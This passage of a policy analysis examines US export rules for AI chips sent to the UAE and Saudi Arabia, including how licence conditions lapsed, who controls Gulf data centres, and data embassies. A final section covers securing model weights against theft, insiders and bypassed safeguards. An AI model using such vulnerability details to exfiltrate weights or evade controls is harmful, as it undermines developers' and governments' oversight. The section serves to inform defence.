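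The public also knows little about exactly what the UAE promised. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return for the July rule, and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The administration would probably answer that the rule rewards commitments from 2025. That may be true, but it is hard to hold the UAE to commitments that outsiders cannot read.

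### The November 2025 conditions

The "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for G42 and Humain are conditions on export licences. Commerce published the maximum quantity each company may receive but very little else. It did not say how often the companies must report, whether the reports name tenants, who may enter the buildings, or what kind of breach would stop deliveries. The requirements could therefore be anything from monthly counts by American inspectors to a questionnaire that G42 fills in itself.

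The negotiations also covered investment. According to Just Security, Commerce reportedly authorised the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. Such pledges can be reasonable conditions of a trade deal, but they do not prevent technology from leaking. They also give the agency that enforces the security terms a second interest that a strict reading of those terms might harm.

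BIS has been more open about its conditions for selling chips to China than about those for the Gulf. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) makes certain sales conditional on third-party testing and customer checks against unauthorised remote access. The Gulf conditions are secret and may well be stricter, but outsiders cannot compare G42's conduct with them as they can compare a Chinese buyer's with the published standard.

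### How the July 2026 rule works

BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a more favourable group that consists mostly of close American allies. But it kept the licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE "by express reference", as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* puts it, and exempted only the recipients on a new list.

The list is BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026). It has three groups:

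- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. Their approval has no expiry date, but it does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees.
- G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. Their approval has no expiry date.

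The government agencies and the American companies, but not G42 and Core42, may also use License Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization), which covers a range of military and other sensitive goods.

An exporter can ship chips without a licence only if the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that receives the goods) and all the end users (the parties that finally use them) are on the list. If Nvidia ships a rack to G42 for OpenAI to use, it needs no licence, because both companies are on the list. If the rack is for the telecoms company e&, Nvidia does need one, because e& is not on the list and the government's approval does not extend to state-owned corporations.

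The same test applies to transfers inside the country. G42 could not simply transfer the rack to e& a year later, but it could transfer it to the armed forces. Much depends on whether a tenant that rents the rack over a network is also an "end user", which is a question for the controls on remote customers.

BIS approved the subsidiaries of the eight American companies in general terms, but for G42 it approved only the companies it named. Khazna, the data-centre developer that G42 has owned jointly with e&, is not on the list. If Khazna took delivery of the chips as ultimate consignee, the exporter would need a licence, even if G42 was the only user.

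### What the list leaves out

The entries for G42 and Core42 contain a name and the kind of goods they may receive. They have no limit on quantity, no security standard, no duty to report and no list of sites. BIS reserved a column for addresses but left it empty, and a note to exporters says that recipients may take delivery at any of their addresses in the UAE. (The note refers to goods under STA, which neither company may receive, so this looks like a slip in the drafting.)

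STA has its own conditions and record-keeping requirements, but they apply only to goods shipped under that exception. Under the rule, AI chips need no licence at all, so the STA conditions don't apply to them.

New companies can join the list by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS will consider the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record but has not said what documents it wants. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) calls the details of the process "thin". Thirty days is very little time for an examination like the one G42 went through. For a company with several sites, checking its Chinese equipment alone could take longer.

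MGX, an Emirati AI investment company, is not on the list, but BIS says in its explanation of the rule that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. MGX cannot insist on this, because it is a statement of policy and not part of the codified text. The arrangement may also leave BIS with more control over MGX than over G42, because exporters still have to apply for licences and BIS can write conditions into each one.

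BIS expects the rule, which covers many goods besides chips, to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, saving 25 hours and $950 in paperwork. But each of those applications would also have let BIS ask who was going to use the goods.

### The end-use rules that survive

Approval under Supplement No. 8 removes the licence requirement based on an item's destination. BIS states in the rule that approval does not override Part 744 of the export regulations, and *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) confirms this. Part 744 sets licence requirements based on who will use an item and for what, including those for companies on the Entity List.

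BIS introduced a licence requirement for Chinese companies' overseas offices in November 2023, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). G42 therefore needs a licence to sell a rack to a Chinese company's branch in Dubai, even though it needed none to buy the rack.

BIS relaxed one part of these rules for the UAE by lifting restrictions on goods for certain missile systems there, including those with a range of at least 300 km. The timing is awkward because technology from G42 allegedly helped China improve its missiles. But the change concerns missile work in the UAE and does not permit anyone to send the goods on to China.

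Part 744 is a weaker safeguard than a good set of licence conditions, because much of it applies only when a company knows, or has reason to know, about a forbidden use. A licence condition can require G42 to identify and report its tenants. The end-use rules penalise companies that ignore warning signs, but they do not by themselves provide for on-site inspections.

### Whether the old conditions lapse

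Critics of the July rule argue that it removed the safeguards in earlier licences. Just Security claims that G42 can now buy chips "without the security conditions the Commerce Department had imposed on earlier shipments". It also claims that the rule lifts limits on Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE, because those limits were in licences that no longer apply.

On G42's side, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and says the decision will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 may keep its safeguards voluntarily, and it has a strong reason to behave well before April 2027, but the critics are concerned with what the law requires it to do.

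The critics are right about new shipments to G42. A licence condition does not apply to a shipment that needs no licence, and BIS put no substitute security conditions for the chips in the list or in the July rule itself.

They were largely right about remote access when they wrote. BIS had held since 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The remaining requirement for Chinese companies applied to sending them chips. A Chinese company that rented chips from G42 received no chips, so a condition in G42's licence was the obvious way to forbid such rentals. Once the licence became unnecessary, American export law did little to restrict an ordinary commercial tenant.

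BIS closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026). The rule requires a licence when a company knows that chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to firms headquartered in China or certain other countries. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS put the licence requirement in Part 744, so approval under Supplement No. 8 does not override it, and G42 has to comply despite being on the list.

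The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it covers whoever holds the chips by then, even a company that had no part in the original export. A licence condition is much easier to lose track of than this rule when the chips change hands.

But the November rule replaces only part of what a licence could require. It does not cover amounts below 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing capacity, or roughly 200 GB300s by Nvidia's published speeds. It also does not restore whatever the old licences required on guards, staff or regular reports.

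Model weights are another gap. Morrison Foerster notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have placed the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control, and that the November rule deleted that category. A supplier that wants to restrict where such weights go or who may handle them will usually have to do so by contract.

### Chips that have already arrived

Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42 before the July rule, but doesn't give a number. Microsoft had also shipped chips to the UAE under earlier licences. The conditions on all these chips may still apply, since the companies accepted them to get the chips.

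The conditions on earlier UAE licences probably did not survive the July rule. Under the paragraph on "terminating license conditions" in section 750.7 of the export regulations, exporters and foreign buyers are no longer bound by an old licence's conditions once the same goods can be exported without a licence. The July rule does not preserve the earlier conditions for the UAE. On a plain reading, any duties G42 had only under its November 2025 licence ended on July 10, 2026, less than eight months after Commerce announced the approval.

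BIS can still punish a breach that predates the change. The chips also remain under American export law, so G42 needs a licence to send them to China or to an Emirati company that is not on the list. If the original licence named an end user that is not on the list, the exporter would still need a licence for that transaction today, which gives BIS a decent argument that the conditions survive.

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of Supplement No. 8, so Humain's conditions should still apply. The two companies received their approvals on the same day with the same promise of rigorous requirements, but within a year only Humain was clearly still subject to them.

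The Microsoft–G42 agreement should also be unaffected, since it does not depend on a licence. If a supplier writes the inspection rights and tenant restrictions from the BIS licence into the sales contract, and states that they continue after any change in export rules, a decision in Washington will not cancel them. The US government could get the same protection by insisting on being a party to the contract, or by signing its own with the buyer.

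### What happens on April 6, 2027

Lawyers have given different dates for the end of G42's approval. Egan and colleagues give April 10, 2027, but the codified note and BIS's explanation of the rule both give April 6, which is exactly 270 days after the rule took effect.

More importantly, the explanation and the note differ on how G42 and Core42 can keep their approval. In the explanation, BIS says that they will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline, which suggests that they keep their approval if they succeed. Whether they succeed depends on how BIS treats their ownership and headquarters. Under the codified note, which does not mention becoming a US company, the approval expires automatically unless BIS gives notice. G42 would be unwise to rely on a change of ownership without getting that notice.

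Expiry would stop further shipments without a licence, but the note does not require G42 to return or switch off chips it already has. There is also no limit on how many it can receive before the approval expires. Just Security writes of "millions" of chips, far more than G42 could install by April, because the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi can supply only 200 MW. But a company that feared losing its approval could order more chips than it had room for and store the surplus.

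By that date, BIS must decide whether to let the approval lapse and go back to licences, extend it as it stands, or extend it with conditions. The application process will not add conditions automatically, since the text defines the scope of an approval only as access to chips, use of STA, or both. To add them, BIS would have to amend G42's entry or obtain a separate signed undertaking. It made the July rule without advance notice or public comment, so it could presumably amend the entry just as quickly.

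## Deciding who owns the data centre and who runs it

BIS is treating the owner's nationality as a safeguard by asking G42 and Core42 to become US companies. A year earlier, the Commerce Department relied on the operator's nationality instead. Either can help, but neither an American shareholder nor an American operating contract determines who can log in to the machines, and Emirati police can enter the building regardless of the contracts.

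### Who holds what under four arrangements

Control of a running data centre depends on who holds the administrator accounts and the encryption keys, which unlock stored data, including model weights. Whoever controls the doors and the power supply can also switch the hardware off or carry it away. Staff usually obey the company that pays them, but in the Gulf many are foreigners who also need a residence permit from the host state.

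Neither the companies nor the governments have published who holds the accounts and keys at the Abu Dhabi sites. The usual division of powers looks like this:

| | American firm owns and operates | Local firm owns, American firm operates | Local firm does both, with monitoring | Local firm becomes American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf example | Amazon's servers at the Saudi AI Zone | Stargate UAE | Humain's AI factories | G42, if a sale goes through |
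| Administrator accounts | American firm | American firm | Local firm | Same staff as before, unless the sale changes this |
| Encryption keys | American firm or its tenants | American firm or its tenants | Local firm or its tenants | Same holders as before, unless the sale changes this |
| Doors and power | American firm, sometimes in a rented building | Local firm | Local firm | Same staff as before, now working for an American company |
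| Payroll | American firm's local subsidiary | Each firm pays its own staff | Local firm | The new American company or its local subsidiary |
| Who can compel | US: the parent company. Host: the subsidiary and everyone on site | US: the operator. Host: the owner and everyone on site | Host. The US has a hold only on the firm's American assets and future supplies | US: the company. Host: everyone on site |
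| Who can prosecute | Both | Both | Host. The US can bring charges but may never get the accused into court | Both, though the staff are still within the host's reach |

The United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. If an engineer in Abu Dhabi gave a Chinese company access to the chips, American prosecutors could charge him, but they would probably have to wait for him to travel.

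The American-owned arrangement keeps local companies furthest from the machines, but it doesn't keep out the host state. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. If an Emirati court ordered Microsoft's local subsidiary to hand over a tenant's files, staff in Abu Dhabi could face prosecution for refusing, and Microsoft could face penalties in the United States if they obeyed.

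An operator can reduce this risk by making sure that on-site staff can't comply with the host government's demands. For example, it could require two employees in the United States to approve any access to model weights. An engineer arrested in Abu Dhabi would then have nothing useful to give up. This would slow repairs, and some work on the hardware will always need people on site.

Stargate UAE splits ownership and operation of the data centre between different companies. G42 pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, and SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) names OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. This split makes covert theft harder, because G42 would have to get past Oracle's logins and an Oracle employee would have to get past G42's guards.

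Having Oracle run the data centre offers much less protection against an open takeover. Encryption keys protect data but not computing power. If G42 locked Oracle out, G42 might be unable to read the disks, but it could erase them, install its own software and use the chips. It would lose maintenance, spare parts and future deliveries, which is a strong deterrent for as long as G42 expects to need more American chips.

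Ownership of the chips matters even when an American company operates them. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggests that Washington would worry most about one national project gathering up all the chips if G42 owned the entire cluster and American companies only rented their portions. It also raises the possibility that the Gulf states could try to seize the chips if AI became important enough to them. American companies are due to get four-fifths of the UAE's chips, so G42 would have five times as many chips if it took the Americans' share.

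A supplier can improve its position by keeping legal title to the chips and a right to remove or destroy them when the contract ends. Title would help in a dispute with G42, especially before a foreign arbitrator, but it would do little against a decision by the Emirati state.

When the local company both owns and operates the data centre, it has all the practical control, and the supplier depends on monitoring. G42 argues that this can be safe. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), its data centres keep the computing systems physically separate from the cameras and cooling, so that an attacker can't use a weakness in one to reach the other. G42 also records activity across the site in enough detail to notice when a customer's computing use suggests it is training a very large model.

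G42 installs the sensors and employs the people who watch them, so Washington would need its own copy of the data and a way to check that it was complete. Washington also has leverage over G42, because the company has been building up computing capacity in the United States, where American courts could freeze it.

### The 2025 promise of American operators

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a stricter policy in May 2025. The National reports that he wrote that "any advanced semiconductor data center in the UAE or abroad" would have to work with operators and cloud providers approved by the US government. He gave Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services as examples. PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports* reports that he said in June that allies could buy AI chips if approved American operators ran both the data centre and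 the cloud that "touches" it.

The Commerce Department's press release announcing the campus includes Lutnick's promise of American operators, but its main text is less clear. It says the campus will be "operated in partnership with several US companies", which leaves room for G42 to run part of it.

The draft agreement, which would last until at least 2027 according to Malay Mail (2025), also reserved a fifth of the UAE's 500,000 chips a year for G42, or 100,000. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) puts G42's total at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. The two figures are compatible if each new chip counts as three to five H100s, because G42 would receive 300,000 chips over three years.

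Neither report says who would run G42's fifth of the chips. If Lutnick meant "any" literally, an American company had to operate those chips too, and G42 would only have owned them.

The first licences, in October 2025, were consistent with the strict reading. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, they covered only chips that American companies would operate and none for G42, which was to get its 20% later. G42 responded by telling Semafor that it could safely both house and own the most advanced chips.

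The approvals for G42 and Humain followed about six weeks later. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) mentions no requirement for an American operator, though the unpublished conditions may have included one. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls for the conditions to be published so that chipmakers and data-centre operators know what requirements to build to. Publication would also show whether Lutnick's policy still applied. Even without such a requirement, American companies may operate some of G42's chips. TNW reports that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said in January that the first deliveries would power the first 200 MW of Stargate.

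The July 2026 rule lists eight American companies (Lutnick's six examples plus Apple and Meta), but nothing in the Federal Register text requires G42 to hire any of them. Under the published law, G42 can now choose whether to have an American operator.

Using a local operator gives up a useful source of legal authority. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a country's data-centre operators abroad as "jurisdictional hooks", because a state can claim authority over its own nationals wherever they are, as well as over what happens on its territory. An American operator in Abu Dhabi therefore has to answer to both the US and Emirati governments, while an Emirati operator answers mainly to its own.

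The same study covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 18% of them. Weighted by investment, their share is 48%, or 56% for projects with reported AI uses. These figures count a company as an operator if it either runs the site or provides its cloud service, so they don't show who holds which powers at a divided site like Stargate. The study could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, and its data collection ended in 2024, before the large Gulf deals. It also cautions that whether a legal claim gives a state control depends on the state's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

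### What it would mean for G42 to become American

G42 has considered several ways of changing its ownership. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was thinking of selling some shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*, 2026). In early September Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars, also according to Al Bayan (*«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات*, 2026).

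According to TNW's summary of a September 4 Bloomberg report, G42 executives had explored selling a majority stake to American companies, and another option was to establish a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions. No deal appears to have followed so far.

These options would change different things, because a company can be American in at least four senses:

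- Place of incorporation: Lawyers could create a Delaware company to hold G42's shares within days. The export regulations' general definition of a "U.S. person" includes any company organised under American law, so it would cover a Delaware company whose only shareholder was Sheikh Tahnoon. American courts and regulators would have a company to sue or fine, but its managers and staff could all stay the same.
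- Majority equity: American investors could own 51% of the shares and still have little say, for instance if their shares carried no votes or an Emirati minority kept a veto. An American fund may also be investing Gulf money. Silver Lake, which already owns part of G42, has had the Emirati state fund Mubadala as a small shareholder since 2020.
- Board control: Directors can replace the chief executive and set the budget, but they depend on managers to tell them what is happening in the building.
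- Operational control: This means the accounts, keys and doors. An American company can hold most of these without owning a single share in the local company.

The July rule defines none of them. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS never explains what it means to become a US company. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* reads the phrase as "U.S.-headquartered", which is a fifth possibility. In the same rule, BIS uses "U.S.-headquartered" for the eight American companies, so it may have meant something else by "U.S. companies", or it may have drafted the sentence loosely.

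If BIS applied to G42 the ultimate-parent test it uses for Chinese companies, moving G42's head office to Texas would not be enough while a parent company remained in Abu Dhabi. But BIS has not said it will, and officials who wanted to approve G42 could decide that almost any of these changes was enough.

TNW argues that American ownership is attractive because it "converts a licence into a property right". That seems too strong. BIS could still remove an American-owned G42 from the list with a new rule, and American shareholders could sell their stake back to Emirati investors after the chips arrived. Ownership would be a better safeguard if BIS defined it and had to approve any resale.

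Selling a majority of G42 to American owners would also have a drawback for the UAE, because it would bring more of G42's data within reach of the Cloud Act. That 2018 law makes American technology companies hand over data in criminal investigations even if they store it abroad. According to Semafor, the UAE and other countries saw such laws as eroding their control over their own data, and G42 began working on secure systems partly in response.

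The Emirati government might therefore prefer a new American company that owned only the chips and the cloud business. This could work reasonably well if the new company had its own staff and administrator accounts. If it instead contracted G42 to run its machines, G42 would still control daily operations despite the American ownership.

### Data embassies

Another proposal is to keep ownership the same but change which country's law applies inside the building. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes a data embassy as a data centre in one country that operates under the jurisdiction of another. Estonia and Luxembourg set the precedent in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important state records at a site in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search the site without Estonian consent.

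Just Security mentions the idea as one that commentators have proposed for the Gulf, but says it is unknown whether American officials have adopted it or whether local partners would agree. A version for AI chips would ask much more of the host than Luxembourg gave up:

- Entry: Police and intelligence officers would need American consent to enter.
- Courts: Local judges could not order anyone to disclose data or let a creditor seize the machines.
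- Staff: Employees could refuse an order from the host government without risking prosecution or the loss of their residence permits.
- Utilities: The government could not cut off power or network connections to force compliance.
- Exit: The supplier could remove or destroy its equipment at the end, even during a dispute.

An ordinary commercial contract cannot grant these immunities. According to EnterpriseAM, the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects diplomatic missions, may not apply to data centres, so the two governments would need a specific agreement. The United States would probably also have to extend its own criminal law. An existing provision covers some offences at American diplomatic and military premises abroad, but not at a private company's data centre.

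The UAE already lets its financial free zones have their own civil and commercial laws, and the one in Abu Dhabi applies English common law. But the zones are still subject to federal criminal law, which matters most to an engineer who refuses an order.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law goes further. Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* describes the plan as a way to reassure foreign companies that their customers' data would be safe in an authoritarian monarchy. *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, a post by the data-centre services company Introl, compares the draft's three types of hub. In a "private hub", a foreign government runs the site for its own use under its own law, and Saudi courts have no access. In an "extended hub", an approved third party runs the site under the foreign country's law, with some cooperation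 with Saudi courts. In a "virtual hub", a Saudi-incorporated company runs the site and the client's home law governs the data, without requiring an agreement between governments.

An extended hub would suit Microsoft or Amazon best. Humain could more easily offer a virtual hub, but then a Saudi company would hold the accounts and keys, and the client's home law would be hard to enforce against it. That law could also be Chinese if Saudi Arabia accepted Chinese clients.

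A data embassy is designed to protect clients from the host state, not to keep unauthorised clients out. Strong immunity could make tenants harder to check, so an agreement would have to give American inspectors access to customer records while keeping Saudi or Emirati police away from them.

Legal immunity also doesn't protect the building from physical attack. Brookings reports that Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. The American company would still depend on the host's armed forces for protection, which would give the host some leverage over it whatever the terms of the agreement.

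### Defence contractors, TikTok and Chinese clouds

The United States has a system for separating ownership from control. When a foreign company buys an American defence contractor that does classified work, the Pentagon requires the buyer to limit its influence. Under a special security agreement, the owner gets seats on the board, but independent American directors with security clearances must outnumber its representatives. Under a stricter proxy agreement, cleared American citizens vote the owner's shares, while the owner keeps the profits and a say in a few decisions, such as selling or dissolving the company.

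A proxy agreement would be a better model for G42 than a sale to passive investors. Sheikh Tahnoon could keep most of the shares while Americans chose the managers and supervised security, and the July rule does not prevent BIS from accepting G42 as a US company under that arrangement. The difficulty is political because the UAE would have to let foreigners run its leading AI company.

Someone still has to check that companies follow these agreements. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon could not ensure that its oversight of such contractors was sufficient. The Pentagon relied on the contractors to report their foreign business dealings and did not systematically collect or analyse the information. Field staff said they lacked the training and research tools for the job. The audit is old and concerned the quality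 of oversight rather than proven leaks. But these contractors were in the United States, and BIS would find it harder to check a company in Abu Dhabi.

Before TikTok changed its ownership, it tried to satisfy Washington by separating its American operations. In 2022 it put American users' data under a separate American unit, with Oracle hosting the data and reviewing the code. That June, BuzzFeed News reported on leaked recordings in which employees said engineers in China had repeatedly accessed American data. Most of the recordings were made before the separation, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that managers still sometimes told staff to share data outside the official channels with colleagues at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

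TikTok also offered the US government a detailed security agreement. Officials rejected it largely because they did not trust ByteDance to comply and doubted that they could detect violations. The code was about two billion lines long, and Oracle estimated that a review would take three years. An AI data centre has less code of its own to examine, but the TikTok case is still a reason to worry about relying on a monitoring system built by the company being monitored.

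Congress then passed a law in 2024 that defines foreign control much more carefully than the July rule defines a US company. Its test covers where a company has its headquarters, whether owners in an adversary country hold at least 20% of it, and whether someone in that country directs it. The law also bars a continuing operational relationship between the American business and its former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

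The TikTok deal that closed in January 2026 shows the limits of a legal definition of control. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new American company, just under the limit. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each took 15%, and most of the directors are American. But ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the new company and has kept other parts of the American business, including advertising. Some members of Congress questioned whether the deal ended the operational relationship between the two companies. ByteDance had to give up its majority because the law set clear tests, but the president decided whether the deal passed them.

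China has required local companies to operate foreign cloud services. 21Vianet runs Microsoft's Azure there, and two other Chinese companies run Amazon's cloud. In 2017 Amazon sold one of its operators the physical equipment for its Beijing cloud, saying that Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating certain cloud technology. China has since loosened its ownership limits in a few pilot zones.

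A local operator can give the host government another way to obtain data, as Apple's arrangement in China shows. In 2018 Apple moved Chinese users' iCloud data to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the company's employees physically managed the servers and that the encryption keys were in the same data centres. Apple said it still controlled the keys, but the Chinese authorities could ask the Guizhou company for data that American law might have stopped Apple from handing over.

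Lutnick's condition resembles the Chinese rule, except that Beijing's chosen operators work in China, where Chinese police can reach both the staff and the machines. The Pentagon has the same advantage with defence contractors, and the part of TikTok that Washington found hardest to control was the part in China. In the Gulf, the United States would be asking an operator to enforce American rules on another state's territory. This is a reason to keep as much of the operator's authority as possible in the United States, where the host's police can't reach it.

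### When ownership and operation come apart

A board vote may not be enough to remove the person running a company in another country, as the chip designer Arm found in China. Arm sold a majority of its Chinese business to local investors in 2018, and in 2020 the joint venture's board voted to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu. He stayed in charge for almost two years. Wu held the company's official seal and remained its registered legal representative, and the board needed the Chinese authorities to register his replacement.

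An American majority on G42's board could face a similar problem if it dismissed a manager whom the Emirati government wanted to keep. The government would decide whether to recognise the change, and the guards would decide whom to let in. It would help if directors could cancel the manager's administrator accounts from the United States, because he could then no longer admit a tenant even if he kept his office.

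Having an American company run a data centre also carries risks, even in the United States. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but often lacked the technical skill to judge what the commands would do. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for that work after the report.

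In Microsoft's arrangement, the company, the customer and the territory were all American, but some of the expertise was in China. Semafor reports that G42 does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centres, which is stricter in that respect. A contract with an American operator should therefore name the countries from which its staff and subcontractors may work on the machines, and should also cover engineers who only advise the person operating them.

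## Securing the building, the staff and the model weights

A data centre that hosts a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) carries a bigger risk than one that only rents out chips, because nobody can recall a model once a thief has copied its weights.

### What a thief gains

The research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole such a model would need only knowledge of its architecture, which they might work out from the weights, and enough chips to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words). They would also be free of the developer's safeguards. A clever prompt may get around these for a while, but theft produces a "fully unconstrained copy", according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field.

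Running models for customers exposes their weights more widely than training does. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, notes that companies run models on rented and shared machines in many places, and that the weights stay the same across millions of requests. A thief therefore has many sites to choose from and plenty of time to copy the weights. This risk applies to the Gulf sites, since Microsoft told CSIS that its new data centres in the UAE would run models rather than train them.

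According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because RAND counts at least one leak of a model that was among the best of its time and says that most advanced intruders go undetected for years.

### Zones and staff

The basic protection is to divide the site so that few people and programs get near the weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft developed with security staff from AI companies, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose "weight enclaves". An enclave is a separate zone inside a network that has no outside connections, and it runs only software the organisation has tested and signed. Each enclave sits in a single building, with shielded racks and entrances designed to stop anyone from following an authorised person in. Microsoft's 2024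 idea of a "vault within a vault" was a simpler version. At a site like Stargate UAE, G42 could guard the outer building while the American operator controlled the door to the enclave.

Staff screening in the Gulf has started with nationality and employer. In December 2024, Axios reported the terms of a US export licence for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. One source said the government had approved the licence that September. The licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and anyone on the Entity List. Axios' sources said this covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. The licence also barred people under Treasury sanctions and prohibited using the chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

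It is unclear whether these terms would have excluded a Chinese citizen who lived in Abu Dhabi and worked for an Emirati company. That person might count as "from" an embargoed country, but the explanation Axios got refers to location and employer. G42's own rule against Chinese nationals in its data centres would exclude the person from those sites. A contract should state whether citizenship alone is enough to exclude someone.

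Rules of this kind are easy to check, since a passport and an employment contract provide most of the evidence, but they don't address the risk that an engineer of another nationality has taken a bribe. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the ways to gain access to model weights, and the experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

A deal needs to require vetting of individual staff. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five tiers, and the top two require interviews with the employee and their references. Only top-tier staff could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even they would have to work in pairs. The draft does not settle whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

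Vetting staff is probably harder in the UAE than in most places. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. Many of the records and references are therefore abroad. The operator could ask the Emirati authorities to help, but that would give the host government a say in who works near the weights.

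It is easier to limit how many people need this scrutiny. Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical. RAND's compromise is to have most engineers work through restricted software that lets them use a model but not copy it.

Microsoft's staffing terms probably lapsed in July 2026 along with the other UAE licence conditions, so an American developer that wants those terms now has to include them in its own contract with the operator.

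### Visitors and maintenance

RAND recommends stricter visitor rules for sites that expect more capable attackers. A basic site logs its visitors, a more secure one bans their phones and other devices near the weights, and the most secure one supervises everyone who enters, including its own staff.

Maintenance workers are a harder problem because they have to touch the machines. Their escorts need to understand the work, and the escorts in Microsoft's "digital escort" arrangement often didn't. Failed disks should never leave the building intact, even when the manufacturer wants them back under warranty.

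The same care should extend to contractors who connect remotely. In April 2026, a contractor's access reportedly let unauthorised users reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows how an outside firm's access can undermine a developer's own controls.

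Visitors can also learn things without touching anything. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some techniques for improving AI systems can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Operators should therefore route official tours away from researchers' offices.

### Encryption and keys

Encrypting stored weights is ordinary practice and protects them if someone steals a disk. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which exposes them. "Confidential computing" reduces this exposure by having the processor block access from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

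Current chips still have security gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, rely on a secure area in a separate processor to isolate their memory. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. That exclusion matters more at Stargate UAE than in Virginia, because the local partner controls the building. *AI Security Priorities* proposes stronger hardware protection for places where today's methods are insufficient, but the parties to a deal signed now can't count on it.

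A developer can keep the encryption keys in the United States and release them only to machines that prove they are running approved software. If someone switched off a rack and moved it, the rack could not load the model again until the developer released the keys. This does not protect weights that a running chip has already decrypted. It also makes the site depend on its international connection, since a machine that restarted during an outage could not load the model.

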